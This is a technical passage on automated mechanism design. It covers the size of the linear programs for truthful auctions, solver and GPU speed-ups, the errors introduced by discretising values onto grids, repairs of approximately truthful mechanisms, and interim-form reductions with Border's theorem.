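When a mechanism has to settle several unrelated yes-or-no issues, each one doubles the number of outcomes. Deterministic design is then NP-complete even with one reporting agent and two types. The chapter gives an algorithm that partly avoids this difficulty for a single agent when the objective does not depend on payments. It adds one issue at a time and keeps a table of the best objective value for every combination of gains from lying. If those gains are whole numbers between −100 and 100, the table needs about 40,000 entries for two types and about 4 × 10²⁷ for four.

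### How quickly the table grows

The size of the program depends on the number of agents n and the number of types per agent T. There are Tⁿ type profiles. At each profile, each of the n agents has T − 1 possible lies, so the DSIC version has

n·Tⁿ·(T − 1) ≈ n·Tⁿ⁺¹

truthfulness constraints. Ex post IR adds n·Tⁿ more. For a fixed n these numbers are polynomial in T, which is why the linear program counts as easy in theory. They are exponential in n.

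T itself can be very large. If a bidder can have k different values for each of m items, it has T = kᵐ types, and the number of DSIC constraints is about

n·k^(m(n+1)).

The table applies this to bidders who value a bundle at the sum of their values for its items. Each truthfulness constraint then has at most 2(m + 1) nonzero coefficients, one for the bidder's probability of winning each of the m items and one for its payment, under both the honest report and the lie.

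| Bidders | Items | Values per item (k) | Types per bidder | Profiles | DSIC constraints | Nonzero coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 2 million | 12 million |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 144 | 20,736 | 6 million | 36 million |
| 2 | 2 | 32 | 1,024 | 1 million | 2.1 billion | 13 billion |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 2,500 | 6.3 million | 31 billion | 188 billion |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1 million | 300 million | 1.8 billion |
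| 2 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million | 2 billion | 16 billion |

With two bidders and two items, the number of constraints grows with the sixth power of k, the number of values per item, so doubling k multiplies the constraints by 64. At k = 10, adding a third bidder multiplies them by 150, and adding a third item instead multiplies them by 1,000. The variables are much less of a problem, since there are only about 38 million probabilities and payments even at k = 50.

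BIC needs only about n·T² constraints, or about 20,000 instead of 2 million in the first row of the table. But each BIC constraint contains the probabilities and payments for every type the rival might have, so it is 100 times longer, and the total number of coefficients is the same. BIC saves memory only if the designer also rewrites the program in a smaller form.

The number of outcomes can also grow exponentially with the number of items, but for additive values this is easy to avoid. Three bidders and ten items allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, allocations. As the thesis chapter shows, a randomised mechanism does not need a separate probability for each of them. Expected utilities depend only on the probability that each item goes to each bidder or stays unsold, so 40 probabilities per profile are enough. This does not reduce the number of profiles. With two possible values per item, each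 bidder has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 types, and three bidders have about a billion profiles.

### The running times of 2003

The thesis chapter measured how these numbers affect computing time. For each type of each agent, the experimenters drew the utility of every outcome at random from the whole numbers 0 to 99. They started from a standard problem with four agents, four outcomes and four types per agent, no payments, no IR constraint, and welfare as the objective, and changed one feature at a time. They stopped any run that took more than six hours or whose program exceeded 400 megabytes. The table shows times in seconds.

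| Problem | Deterministic, DSIC | Randomised, DSIC | Deterministic, BIC | Randomised, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.32 | 1.32 | 1.68 | 0.06 |
| 3 agents | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 5 agents | 709.85 | 48.19 | 10.47 | 0.52 |
| 5 types | 563.73 | 14.33 | 36.60 | 0.21 |
| 5 outcomes | 10.91 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Ex post IR | 8.20 | 1.38 | 1.67 | 0.12 |
| Payments allowed, not counted as a loss | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
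| Revenue as the objective | over 6 hours | 1.89 | 84.66 | 3.47 |

Adding agents or types greatly increased the running time, while adding outcomes or participation constraints barely changed it. Two of the four versions ran faster with five outcomes than with four, which suggests that the random draws mattered more than the extra outcome. The randomised BIC version took 1.56 seconds with 100 outcomes. Weakening DSIC to BIC usually saved time. Exceptions included the deterministic version with payments that did not count as a loss and the randomised version with revenue as the objective, which both took about twice as long under BIC.

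The difficulty of the program depended heavily on the objective. Payments made welfare problems easier, presumably because VCG already solves them. Maximising revenue was much harder. The solver found no optimal deterministic DSIC mechanism within six hours, but it solved the randomised version of the same problem in 1.89 seconds. The integer variables clearly caused this difference, since both versions have the same number of profiles.

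These programs were tiny compared with those in the previous table. The standard problem has 256 profiles and 3,072 DSIC constraints. Adding a fifth agent multiplies the constraints by 5, but it multiplied the solving time by 37 for the randomised version, which is a linear program, and by 85 for the deterministic one. Adding a fifth type multiplies the constraints by 3.3, and it multiplied the times by 11 and 68 respectively. Even the linear program's solving time therefore grew slightly faster than the square of the number of constraints. This estimate rests on very few measurements, but it suggests that doubling a program's size will more than double the time needed to solve it.

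For randomised BIC mechanisms, memory was the limit. The solver needed 33 seconds for seven agents and 68 seconds for twelve types, but the program exceeded 400 megabytes with eight agents or fourteen types.

These results may be pessimistic because the utilities were random. In a real auction, one bidder's gain is usually another's loss, and solvers can exploit such regularities. The auction with three bidders and eight types per bidder from the previous section took 5.90 seconds to solve, while random problems with the same dimensions took 14.28 seconds on average.

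### What two decades of faster solvers buy

Solvers have become much faster since then. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best solvers from around 2001, including CPLEX 7, with the best from 2020, running both on the same modern computer to separate improvements in algorithms from improvements in hardware. For linear programs, algorithms had become about 9 times faster and hardware about 20 times faster, for a combined speedup of 180 times. For mixed integer programs, algorithms had become about 50 times faster, which brings the combined speedup to 1,000 times.

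If solving time were proportional to the number of constraints, a thousandfold speed-up would let a solver handle 1,000 times as many constraints in the same time. With two bidders and two items, the number of constraints grows as k⁶, where k is the number of values per item, so k could increase by a factor of the sixth root of 1,000, or about 3.2. The designer could therefore move from 10 values per item to about 32.

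Even this is optimistic. The factor of 1,000 applies to mixed integer programs, whose running time can grow much faster than their size. For linear programs, the factor of 180 would raise k from 10 to about 24, or only to about 15 if time grows with the square of the number of constraints, as the 2003 measurements suggest.

Adding agents is even harder. The deterministic problem with five agents, which took 710 seconds in 2003, should now take less than a second. But if each further agent multiplies the time by 85, a thousandfold speed-up allows only one or two more in the same time.

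Speed-ups vary widely between programs, and the average can understate the progress on a particular one. When Koch and colleagues ran nine mixed integer programs on old and new systems, the speed-up ranged from 33 to almost 44,000. The factor of 50 for algorithms also counts only problems that both generations of solvers could solve. Of the 240 benchmark problems in MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of mixed integer programs, the old solvers could not solve 149 within a day, even on a modern computer. The new ones needed a geometric mean of 104 seconds. The revenue problem that ran for more than six hours in 2003 may therefore take seconds today or still be too hard to solve, and the only reliable way to find out is to run it.

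Memory has grown too. In 1999, one research group's machine could hold a linear program with at most about 3.4 million nonzero coefficients, which is smaller than even the program in the first row of the size table. By 2020, a commercial solver could solve a program with more than 1.3 billion nonzero coefficients in about an hour and a half.

### Linear programs on graphics processors

None of the leading solvers used graphics processors (GPUs) in 2020, according to Koch and colleagues. The standard methods are poorly suited to GPUs because they have to factorise large matrices, which takes a lot of memory and is difficult to divide among thousands of small processors. This applies both to the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the set of feasible solutions, and to interior-point methods, which move through its interior.

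Newer solvers use a method called primal–dual hybrid gradient (PDHG), which alternately adjusts a provisional solution and the penalties for violating each constraint. Each step mostly multiplies the constraint matrix by a vector, which GPUs do very well. *cuPDLPx* (Lu, Peng and Yang, 2025) reports a solver of this kind that is 7 to 11.5 times faster than its predecessor on two standard benchmarks. The typical gain over a good conventional solver is smaller. In *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025), a GPU solver called HPR-LP was about 1.9 times faster than Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, on 18 large linear programs. With two bidders and two items, a 1.9-fold speedup raises k by about 11% at best.

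The gains are more impressive for programs too large for conventional methods. In *D-PDLP*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) spread the computation over several GPUs, but one machine still had to hold the whole program at the start and the whole solution at the end. In *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) removed that limit by keeping the program divided from start to finish. Their solver, ShardLP, took 9.9 minutes on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs to solve a program with 6.3 billion nonzero coefficients. An earlier version of the method had taken 21 hours on a conventional 32-core computer. The stopping rule for this benchmark allowed a gap of up to 1% between the solution's value and the proven bound. ShardLP solved their largest program, which had 13.6 billion variables and 40.8 billion nonzero coefficients, in 32 minutes on 76 GPUs.

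By this measure, the program for the auction with two bidders, two items and k = 32 is no longer too large. It has 13 billion coefficients, fewer than the 16 billion in a program that Deza and colleagues solved on twelve H200s in about four hours. Their record of 40.8 billion would correspond to k = 38. At k = 50, the program would be 4.6 times the size of the record. ShardLP stores every coefficient twice, using about 12 bytes per copy, so at that size the matrix alone would take up 4.5 terabytes, or the full memory of about 30 H200s.

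The difficulty also depends on the number of steps PDHG needs, which varies enormously. One of the programs with billions of coefficients took 1,200 steps, while a program from physics with only 125 million took 935,040 steps and eight hours on eight older GPUs. ShardLP failed to solve a harder program of the same size. Deza and colleagues tested routing, matching, shipping and similar problems, but no mechanism design. Their largest programs also have many more variables than constraints, whereas a DSIC program has many more constraints than variables. A designer should therefore time the solver on a few small values of k before renting a cluster for a large one.

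The solver's accuracy also matters, because a violated truthfulness constraint means that some bidder can gain by lying. Rothberg (2026), in *Using a MIP Solver as a PDHG-Based MIP Heuristic*, explains how conventional and PDHG solvers differ in accuracy. Conventional solvers normally stop only when no single constraint is off by more than 10⁻⁶. PDHG solvers usually limit the combined violation of all constraints, relative to the combined size of the constants on their right-hand sides. As a result, their largest single violations are nearly a million times larger on average.

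In an auction program, this rule becomes looser as the grid becomes finer. The truthfulness constraints have 0 on the right-hand side, but each item at each profile adds a constraint with a 1, which limits the bidders' total probability of winning that item to at most 1. At k = 32 there are about 2.1 million of these constraints, and the square root of the sum of their squared right-hand sides is about 1,450. A tolerance of 10⁻⁴, which is common in academic software, then permits a combined violation of 0.145. If all of it fell on one truthfulness constraint, a bidder whose values lie between 0 and 1 could gain 0.145 by lying. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸, which Lu and colleagues also tested, reduces the possible gain to about 0.000014.

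The violation is normally spread over many constraints, so the actual regret should be much smaller than these limits. But a designer who wants a guarantee has to check the constraints one by one. Deza and colleagues did this for their largest programs and accepted a solution only if it violated no constraint by more than 10⁻⁶ times the sum of 1 and the absolute value of that constraint's right-hand side. A truthfulness constraint has a right-hand side of 0, so the gain from lying is at most 10⁻⁶.

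GPUs have so far helped less with deterministic mechanisms. Branch and bound solves a long series of slightly different linear programs. Conventional solvers do this efficiently because the simplex method can start from the previous solution, and they rely on accurate solutions to prove bounds. Rothberg, who works at Gurobi, replaced the linear programming method in Gurobi's integer solver with PDHG on a GPU. Some of the solver's most powerful techniques stopped working or became less effective, and the modified version usually did worse than the normal one on a broad set of test problems. It found good solutions much faster, though, on some problems where conventional methods were very slow to solve the first linear program. A designer could use it to find a good deterministic auction quickly, but not to prove that the auction is optimal.

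## Replacing continuous values with a grid

To fit continuous values into an exact program, the designer divides the range of values into cells and uses one grid value to represent each cell. The solver then finds the optimum assuming that bidders have only the grid values. The revenue at that optimum can be far above what real bidders would pay, and real bidders may have reason to lie about their values or not take part.

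### One item and one buyer

Suppose a seller offers one item to a buyer whose value is uniform between 0 and 1. At a price of p, the buyer accepts with probability 1 − p, so the seller earns p(1 − p) on average. The best price is 0.5, which earns 0.25.

Dividing the range into five cells and rounding every value up gives grid values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, each with probability 0.2. At a price of 0.6, three of the five types buy, for a revenue of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Prices of 0.4 and 0.8 would earn 0.32 each, so the LP's solution is a price of 0.6. The LP's optimal revenue of 0.36 is 44% more than any mechanism can earn from the real buyer.

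The error comes from buyers with values between 0.4 and 0.6, whom the LP treats as if their value were 0.6. If the seller rounds their reports up and charges them 0.6, these buyers lose up to 0.2, which violates IR. If buyers may refuse, only those with values of at least 0.6 accept, and the seller earns 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

Other ways of rounding give different errors:

| Rounding | Grid | LP price | Revenue on the grid | Revenue from real buyers |
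|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| To the middle of the cell | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Down | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The middle row finds the best price only because 0.5 happens to lie at the centre of a cell.

In this example, the error in the grid's revenue estimate is much larger than the revenue lost by using its price. With an even number k of grid values, rounding up overstates the optimal revenue by exactly 1/(2k), or 0.05 with ten values and 0.01 with fifty. A price that differs from 0.5 by d reduces revenue by only d², so the price of 0.6 loses 0.01. A seller with one item and one buyer can therefore use the price from a fairly coarse grid and ignore its revenue estimate.

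### Two items and two bidders

With more items and bidders, the overstatement is larger and the remedy less obvious. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) solved the DSIC program for two bidders and two items, with all values uniform between 0 and 1 and rounded up. Each bidder values a bundle at the sum of its values for the items. The best DSIC auction known at the time earns about 0.876 from bidders whose values are not rounded. It comes from GemNet, a neural-network method introduced in *GEMNET* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024).

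| Values per item | Exact LP optimum | Excess over 0.876 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5625 | 78% |
| 4 | 1.2275 | 40% |
| 8 | 1.0574 | 21% |
| 10 | 1.0212 | 17% |

The figure in the top row is more than the items are worth. The higher of two uniform values averages 2/3, so even a seller who knew the bidders' values would earn only 4/3, or about 1.333, from both items. With ten values per item, the LP optimum is still 0.145 above 0.876. At least 0.129 of that gap must be grid error, because Jiang and colleagues also proved that no DSIC auction can earn more than 0.892.

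From twelve values per item, the LP was too large for them to solve. More computing power would reduce the excess revenue only slowly, because the excess shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k. If 0.876 is close to the true optimum, even a grid of 38 values per item, which would match the record program on GPUs in size, would still overstate revenue by about 0.04. Jiang and colleagues computed upper bounds on the LP optimum of 0.9433 for 25 values per item and 0.9082 for 50, which agree with this estimate.

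These inflated figures can still provide upper bounds on revenue. For uniform values rounded up, Jiang and colleagues proved that splitting every cell into equal parts never raises the LP optimum, and that the optimum on any such grid is an upper bound on revenue in the continuous problem. For other distributions, they had to add a correction proportional to cell width, which they describe as loose on coarse grids. For one such distribution, whose density falls linearly from 2 at zero to 0 at one, they found an upper bound of 0.588 on a grid of 50 values per item, compared with 0.558 for GemNet. That 0.588 does not include the correction, so it bounds revenue only on the grid.

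### Rounding what bidders report

To use a grid mechanism with real bidders, the designer must decide how to handle reports that fall between grid points. The simplest rule replaces each report with a nearby grid type and applies the outcome for that type. Conitzer, Feng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* that the resulting mechanism is only approximately truthful.

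The size of the possible gain follows from the definitions. Suppose a bidder's true values are vⱼ and the rule rounds them to Rⱼ. A bidder with the rounded values would gain nothing by lying, so the real bidder can gain at most

Σⱼ (vⱼ − Rⱼ)·(xⱼ(r) − xⱼ(R))

by reporting r, where xⱼ is its probability of winning item j. With m items and cells of width Δ, this is never more than mΔ. For two items and ten values per item, the limit is 0.2. Rounding to the middle of the cell halves it. Rounding down leaves it unchanged but protects IR, because a truthful bidder's real values are never below the values the mechanism uses.

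A small auction shows how rounding can let a bidder gain by misreporting. The seller rounds each reported value for items A and B up to 0.5 or 1. Bidder 1 gets the item with the higher rounded value, or B if they are equal, and bidder 2 gets the other. Each bidder pays 0.5. When the true values lie on the grid, this auction is DSIC and individually rational. But if bidder 1 values A at 0.9 and B at 0.6, both values round to 1, so the bidder gets B and a profit of 0.1. By reporting a value of 0.5 for B, the bidder gets A and a profit of 0.4.

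The seller could instead let bidders choose from a menu of the combinations of items and payment that the grid reports lead to. With one buyer, choosing the favourite entry is always truthful, because the menu doesn't depend on the buyer's report. Revenue can still fall, since a buyer who barely prefers an expensive entry on the grid may switch to a much cheaper one.

A proportional discount on all prices limits this loss because it lowers high prices by more than low ones. Suppose that before the discount no buyer could gain more than ε by switching entries, and that the seller then multiplies every price by 1 − η. A buyer who should have chosen an entry originally priced at p now chooses one originally priced at p − ε/η or more. The seller therefore receives at least (1 − η)(p − ε/η). If ε is 0.01 and η is 0.1, the loss is at most a tenth of the original revenue plus 0.09.

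Wang and colleagues note that rounding with discounted prices does not generalise to several bidders. One obstacle appears in the small auction, where bidder 2 was going to get A because bidder 1's rounded values were equal. If bidder 1 switches to A, both bidders are due the same item. The seller could solve this by serving bidder 1 first, since bidder 1's options never depend on bidder 2. But revenue-maximising auctions usually make each bidder's options depend on the other's report, so neither bidder can go first.

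### Restoring truthfulness on average

A mechanism is *ε-BIC* if a bidder of any type can gain at most ε on average by lying. A BIC mechanism on a grid becomes ε-BIC when the seller rounds real reports. Conitzer and colleagues warn that bidders who take part repeatedly may learn to exploit even small gains, and the designer can then no longer rely on the predicted revenue or welfare. Under BIC, there are ways to repair the rounded auction.

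Most repairs use a technique called *replica–surrogate matching*, which Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction*. The seller carries out these steps for each bidder:

1. Draw some random types from the bidder's prior and add the type that the bidder reported. These are the replicas.
2. Draw the same number of new types from the prior. These are the surrogates.
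3. Calculate how much each replica would gain on average if it took part in the original auction, at slightly discounted prices, under each surrogate's type.
4. Match replicas with surrogates so that the total gain is as large as possible, and charge the bidder the VCG payment for its match.
5. Enter the matched surrogate's type in the original auction on the bidder's behalf.

VCG makes it optimal for the bidder to report truthfully in the matching. The bidder's true type is a draw from the prior, so when every replica has a match, the surrogate that represents the bidder also follows the prior. The other bidders therefore face the same distribution of reports as before. If bidders instead chose their favourite grid reports, that distribution would change, and so would the average outcomes the original auction relied on.

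For n bidders whose values for every outcome lie between 0 and 1, the procedure of Cai and colleagues loses at most a constant times n√ε in revenue, provided that agents can always opt out. In earlier versions, step 3 took exponential time because computing an exact average requires going through every combination of the other bidders' types. Estimating the averages from samples is faster, but even a tiny error can give bidders a reason to lie again. Cai and colleagues choose the matching at random from samples without estimating the averages, which makes the procedure exact and fast. If agents cannot opt out, a different version loses at most a constant times nTε, where T is the number of types per agent.

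Conitzer and colleagues repair the mechanism without surrogates. They draw an arrow from each type to every type whose outcome it likes at least as much as its own. When the arrows form a loop in which some type strictly prefers the next type's outcome, the procedure gives each type in the loop the outcome of the next. If the types have different probabilities, it moves only a fraction of the outcomes. Once no such loop remains, it lowers the payment of a type that still wants to lie, along with the payments of all types that would otherwise envy it. It repeats these steps until no type gains by lying. Welfare never falls, and revenue falls by at most ε times the total number of types.

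Protecting welfare can cost the seller most of its revenue, as a slightly altered version of one of their examples shows. A seller has 100 versions of a product and faces one buyer with 100 equally likely types. Type j values version j at slightly more than j cents, version j − 1 at exactly j cents, and every other version at zero. Suppose the seller charges j cents for version j. Revenue would average 50.5 cents if each type bought its own version, but every type except the first would gain almost a cent by buying the version below instead. To keep every type buying its own version, the seller has to cut all prices to about one cent. If the seller keeps the original prices and lets buyers take the cheaper version, revenue still averages about 49.5 cents and welfare hardly changes.

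Neither guarantee is much help on the grids that solvers can handle. With two bidders, two items and ten values per item, ε could be as large as 0.2. Even with the constant set to 1, n√ε is then 0.89, which is more than the best known auction earns. With 1,000 values per item, it drops to about 0.09. The bound based on the number of types doesn't limit the loss for continuous values, since there are infinitely many types. For a single buyer with equally likely types, Conitzer and colleagues replace the number of types with the number of distinct menu entries. But a grid with k values for each of two items can produce k² entries, while ε may be as large as 2/k, so the bound on the loss is 2k, which grows as the grid becomes finer. The actual loss may be far smaller than these worst-case bounds, but the designer has to measure it.

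Conitzer and colleagues also consider mechanisms whose regret is at most ε on average over all type profiles, the kind of approximate truthfulness that neural networks usually achieve. Their repair makes such a mechanism BIC if types are independent and uniformly distributed. For other distributions, they show that a repair that preserves welfare can cost a lot of revenue even with one agent, because average regret can be low even when a rare type has very large regret.

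### Why the repairs do not produce DSIC auctions

All these procedures work with averages over the other bidders' types, so they guarantee only BIC. No procedure can turn every BIC auction into a DSIC one without losing revenue. Conitzer and colleagues show this with Yao's example, in which two bidders value each of two items at 1 or 2 with equal probability. A BIC auction earns 3.1875, but the best DSIC auction earns 3.125. Converting that BIC auction to DSIC loses at least 1.96% of its revenue, however small ε is.

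This leaves open whether a designer could start from a mechanism with low regret at every profile, such as a rounded DSIC auction, and make it exactly DSIC with little loss. In 2020, Conitzer and colleagues listed as open a closely related question about mechanisms with low average regret. Wang and colleagues knew of no answer in 2024, and none appears to have been published since. GemNet produces auctions that are DSIC for continuous values, but it does this by adjusting the prices on learned menus and leaving safety margins between grid points.

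### When truthfulness extends to the values in between

Lundy and Fu (2020), in *Limitations of Incentive Compatibility on Discrete Type Spaces*, ask whether every mechanism that is DSIC on a finite set of types can be extended to the types in between, while remaining DSIC and keeping the same outcomes on the original set.

For a single item, a mechanism designed on a grid can be extended to continuous values, as Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg showed in 2015. Bidders choose from the grid reports. If a winner pays the lowest grid value that would have won, a bidder whose value lies between two grid points does best to report the lower one, whatever the others do. With several items, the best grid report may depend on the rivals' reports, which bidders would have to guess.

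Lundy and Fu prove that an extension still exists if the designer can always give any agent less, as in an auction where items may stay unsold. If exactly one bidder reports a type outside the original set, that bidder gets its favourite menu entry, or nothing if every entry costs more than it is worth to the bidder, and the other bidders get nothing. If two or more bidders report such types, nobody gets anything. Nobody can gain by lying, because a bidder whose rival reports a type outside the set gets nothing whatever it reports itself.

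This solves the problem without losing the seller any revenue when in-between types are possible in principle but have probability zero. But with continuous values, practically every bidder has an in-between type, so an auction with two or more bidders would almost never sell anything. The theorem therefore gives no usable way to convert a grid auction into one for continuous values.

Even this limited guarantee fails when the designer cannot withhold things, as in scheduling problems where every job must be done or housing allocation where everyone must get a home. Lundy and Fu construct a mechanism for two agents in which one agent's outcome restricts what the other can receive. One type of the first agent, between grid points, would lie unless it got a particular outcome, but giving it that outcome gives the second agent a reason to lie, even if lotteries are allowed.

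The loss of revenue can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a seller must give a buyer exactly one of ten goods. With probability 0.9 the buyer values every good at 1, and otherwise it values just one of them at 1 and the rest at 0. The seller can give each type a good it wants and charge 1. Now add a type that has probability zero and values every good at 0.1, and require truthfulness and IR for it too. The seller can charge this type at most 0.1, and a buyer who values every good at 1 will claim to be this type unless it also pays at most 0.1. Revenue falls from 1 to at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19.

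### Choosing a grid

Whether to round values up or down depends on the designer's goal. If values are uniform, dividing their range into equal cells and rounding up gives a valid upper bound on revenue at any grid size. Rounding down is safer for a mechanism that real bidders will use, because it preserves individual rationality.

The placement of the grid points also matters. In the one-item example, rounding values down to a grid of only 0 and 0.5 gives the best price and the correct revenue of 0.25, while using five evenly spaced points does not. A designer who doesn't know where the important prices are can solve a coarse program first, then add grid points near the values at which the allocation changes. Jiang and colleagues' ceiling requires equal cells, so it does not apply to such a grid.

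An optimum that keeps moving as the grid becomes finer is the clearest sign that the grid is too coarse. In the auction with two bidders and two items, going from eight to ten values per item lowered the LP optimum by 3.4%. If the error shrinks in proportion to 1/k, these two results imply a limit of (10 × 1.0212 − 8 × 1.0574)/2, or about 0.876, which matches the revenue of the best known auction. The results for four and eight values imply 0.887. Extrapolation therefore gives a much better estimate than any single LP, but it is not guaranteed to be accurate. In the one-item example, the results for five and ten values imply 0.24, which is below the true optimum.

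The designer can also try the same grid on a similar problem with a known solution. For one buyer and two items with uniform values, the optimal revenue is 0.549, and Jiang and colleagues computed an upper bound of 0.569 on a grid of 50 values per item. This error of nearly 4% is larger than the 1.8% gap between GemNet's auction and the proven upper bound for two bidders, and most of a designer's grids will be coarser.

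Finally, the designer should draw type profiles from the continuous distribution and run the rounded mechanism on them. This shows the mechanism's revenue when bidders are honest, how often an honest bidder loses money, and how much a bidder could gain by reporting a different grid point. If the revenue is well below the LP optimum, or the gains are large compared with the payments, the grid is too coarse for the mechanism to be useful.

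## Shrinking the exact program

A finer grid makes an exact program more accurate but larger. Designers can often offset this growth without giving up the exact optimum. The largest saving comes under BIC, which restricts only averages.

### Keeping only the averages

Suppose n bidders with independent types compete for m items, and each values a bundle at the sum of its values for the items. Under BIC, a bidder who considers lying compares two averages over the other bidders' types. The designer can therefore replace the separate entries for each type profile with

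- πᵢⱼ(t), the average probability that bidder i gets item j when it reports type t;
- qᵢ(t), the average amount that bidder i then pays.

These averages make up the *interim form* of the mechanism. If vⱼ(t) is type t's value for item j, truthfulness requires

Σⱼ vⱼ(t)·πᵢⱼ(t) − qᵢ(t) ≥ Σⱼ vⱼ(t)·πᵢⱼ(r) − qᵢ(r) for every bidder i, true type t and lie r.

Ex interim IR requires the left side to be at least zero. With T types per bidder, the program has n·T·(m + 1) unknowns instead of n·Tⁿ·(m + 1). The table shows the number of nonzero coefficients in the truthfulness constraints.

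| Bidders | Items | Values per item | Full program | Interim form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 12 million | 120,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 188 billion | 75 million |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 1.8 billion | 180,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 6 × 10²³ | 600,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 16 billion | 16 million |

Adding bidders now enlarges the program very little, but adding items still enlarges it greatly because items multiply the number of types. The reduction also requires types to be independent, since one average per report would not be enough if they were correlated.

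### Which averages an auction can deliver

The interim program needs one more kind of constraint, as a small example shows. Two bidders each value a single item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. Let π(1) and π(2) be either bidder's chance of winning with each value. The seller can charge a low-value bidder its full expected value, π(1). A high-value bidder could pose as a low-value one and keep a surplus of π(1), so the seller can charge it at most 2π(2) − π(1). Revenue per bidder is the average of the two payments, π(2).

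If the only limit is that probabilities cannot exceed 1, the solver sets π(2) = 1 and returns a revenue of 2. No auction can earn that much, because the higher of the two values averages only 1.75. The solution gives the same item to both bidders whenever both have high values.

*Border's theorem*, which the economist Kim Border proved in 1991 for identical bidders and others later extended to different ones, says exactly which averages are possible. Pick any set Sᵢ of types for each bidder. The winner cannot have a type from these sets more often than such a type is present:

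Σᵢ Σₜ∈Sᵢ fᵢ(t)·πᵢ(t) ≤ 1 − Πᵢ (1 − Σₜ∈Sᵢ fᵢ(t)),

where fᵢ(t) is the probability that bidder i has type t. Every auction clearly satisfies these conditions. The theorem adds the converse, that some auction delivers any averages that satisfy all of them.

In the example, taking only the high types gives π(2) ≤ 3/4, and taking all types gives π(1) + π(2) ≤ 1. Revenue is therefore at most 1.5, which is what Myerson's auction earns. The second constraint alone would allow π(2) = 0.8 and π(1) = 0.2. The seller would then hand out one item on average, but a high type would have to win 80% of auctions when only 75% include one.

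There are 2^(nT) ways to choose the sets, far too many to list. Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg (2011), in *A Constructive Approach to Reduced-Form Auctions with Applications to Multi-Item Mechanism Design*, proved that nT of the conditions are enough. For identical bidders, it suffices to sort the types by their chance of winning and check the top type, the top two, and so on. For different bidders, this can miss a violation, as in one of their examples:

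| Bidder and type | Probability of the type | Chance of winning | Adjusted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 2, high | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bidder 1, high | 1/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| Bidder 2, low | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| Bidder 1, low | 7/8 | 0 | 0 |

No auction can deliver these chances. Bidder 2 has a high type half the time and then always wins, so bidder 1 can win at most half the time. Sorting types by their chance of winning does not reveal the problem, because it puts bidder 2's low type above bidder 1's high type, and every condition on the resulting list holds. The adjusted chance is a type's chance of winning multiplied by the probability that the same bidder has a type with an equal or lower chance. Sorting by the adjusted chance puts the two high types first. One of them would have to win with probability 1/2 + 5/64 = 37/64, but at least one is present with probability only 36/64.

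Once the averages pass the test, the seller still needs an auction that produces them. Cai and colleagues build one from rankings of all the bidders' types. Each ranking gives the item to the bidder whose type ranks highest, and a random draw from at most nT + 1 rankings can produce any possible set of averages. For π(2) = 3/4 and π(1) = 1/4, a coin toss between two rankings is enough. Both put high types above low ones, but one breaks ties in favour of bidder 1 and the other in favour of bidder 2.

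### From one item to several

With additive bidders, averages for several items are possible exactly when the averages for each item are possible on their own. The seller can allocate each item by its own rankings, without looking at who gets the others. But each ranking uses a bidder's whole type, so optimising each item separately can lose revenue. If one buyer values each of two items independently at 1 or 2 with equal probability, the seller can expect to earn at most 2 by pricing the items separately, but 2.25 by selling them only as a pair at a price of 3.

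The designer can solve the program in a loop:

1. Solve the linear program with the truthfulness and participation constraints and any Border conditions found so far.
2. For each item, sort the bidders' types by adjusted chance and check the nT conditions.
3. If a condition fails, add it to the program and return to step 1.
4. If all conditions hold, break the averages down into rankings.

Step 2 is a *separation oracle*, a procedure that either accepts a proposed solution or returns a constraint that it violates. In the two-value example, the program starts with a revenue of 2, the oracle returns π(2) ≤ 3/4, and the revenue drops to 1.5. Cai and colleagues combine the oracle with the ellipsoid method, a linear programming algorithm that guarantees a running time polynomial in n, m and T. The loop is easier to run with ordinary software but lacks that guarantee. Alaei and colleagues give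 a formulation that can be written out once instead, which adds roughly (nT)² variables and inequalities for each item.

Under ex interim IR, a bidder might have to pay even when it receives nothing. The seller can avoid this without losing expected revenue by charging each bidder a fixed share of the value it receives. With π(2) = 3/4 and π(1) = 1/4, the high type pays 1.25 on average for an expected value of 1.5. The seller can charge it five-sixths of its value, or 1.67, when it wins and nothing when it loses.

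### Why averages are not enough for DSIC

The auction just described is BIC but not DSIC. If a bidder with value 2 knew that its rival's value was 1, it could report 1, win half the time at a price of 1 and gain 0.5 on average, compared with 0.33 from reporting truthfully. The seller could instead charge a high type 1.5 against a low rival and 2 against a high one. That auction is DSIC but has the same averages, so one cannot tell from the interim form whether an auction is DSIC or only BIC.

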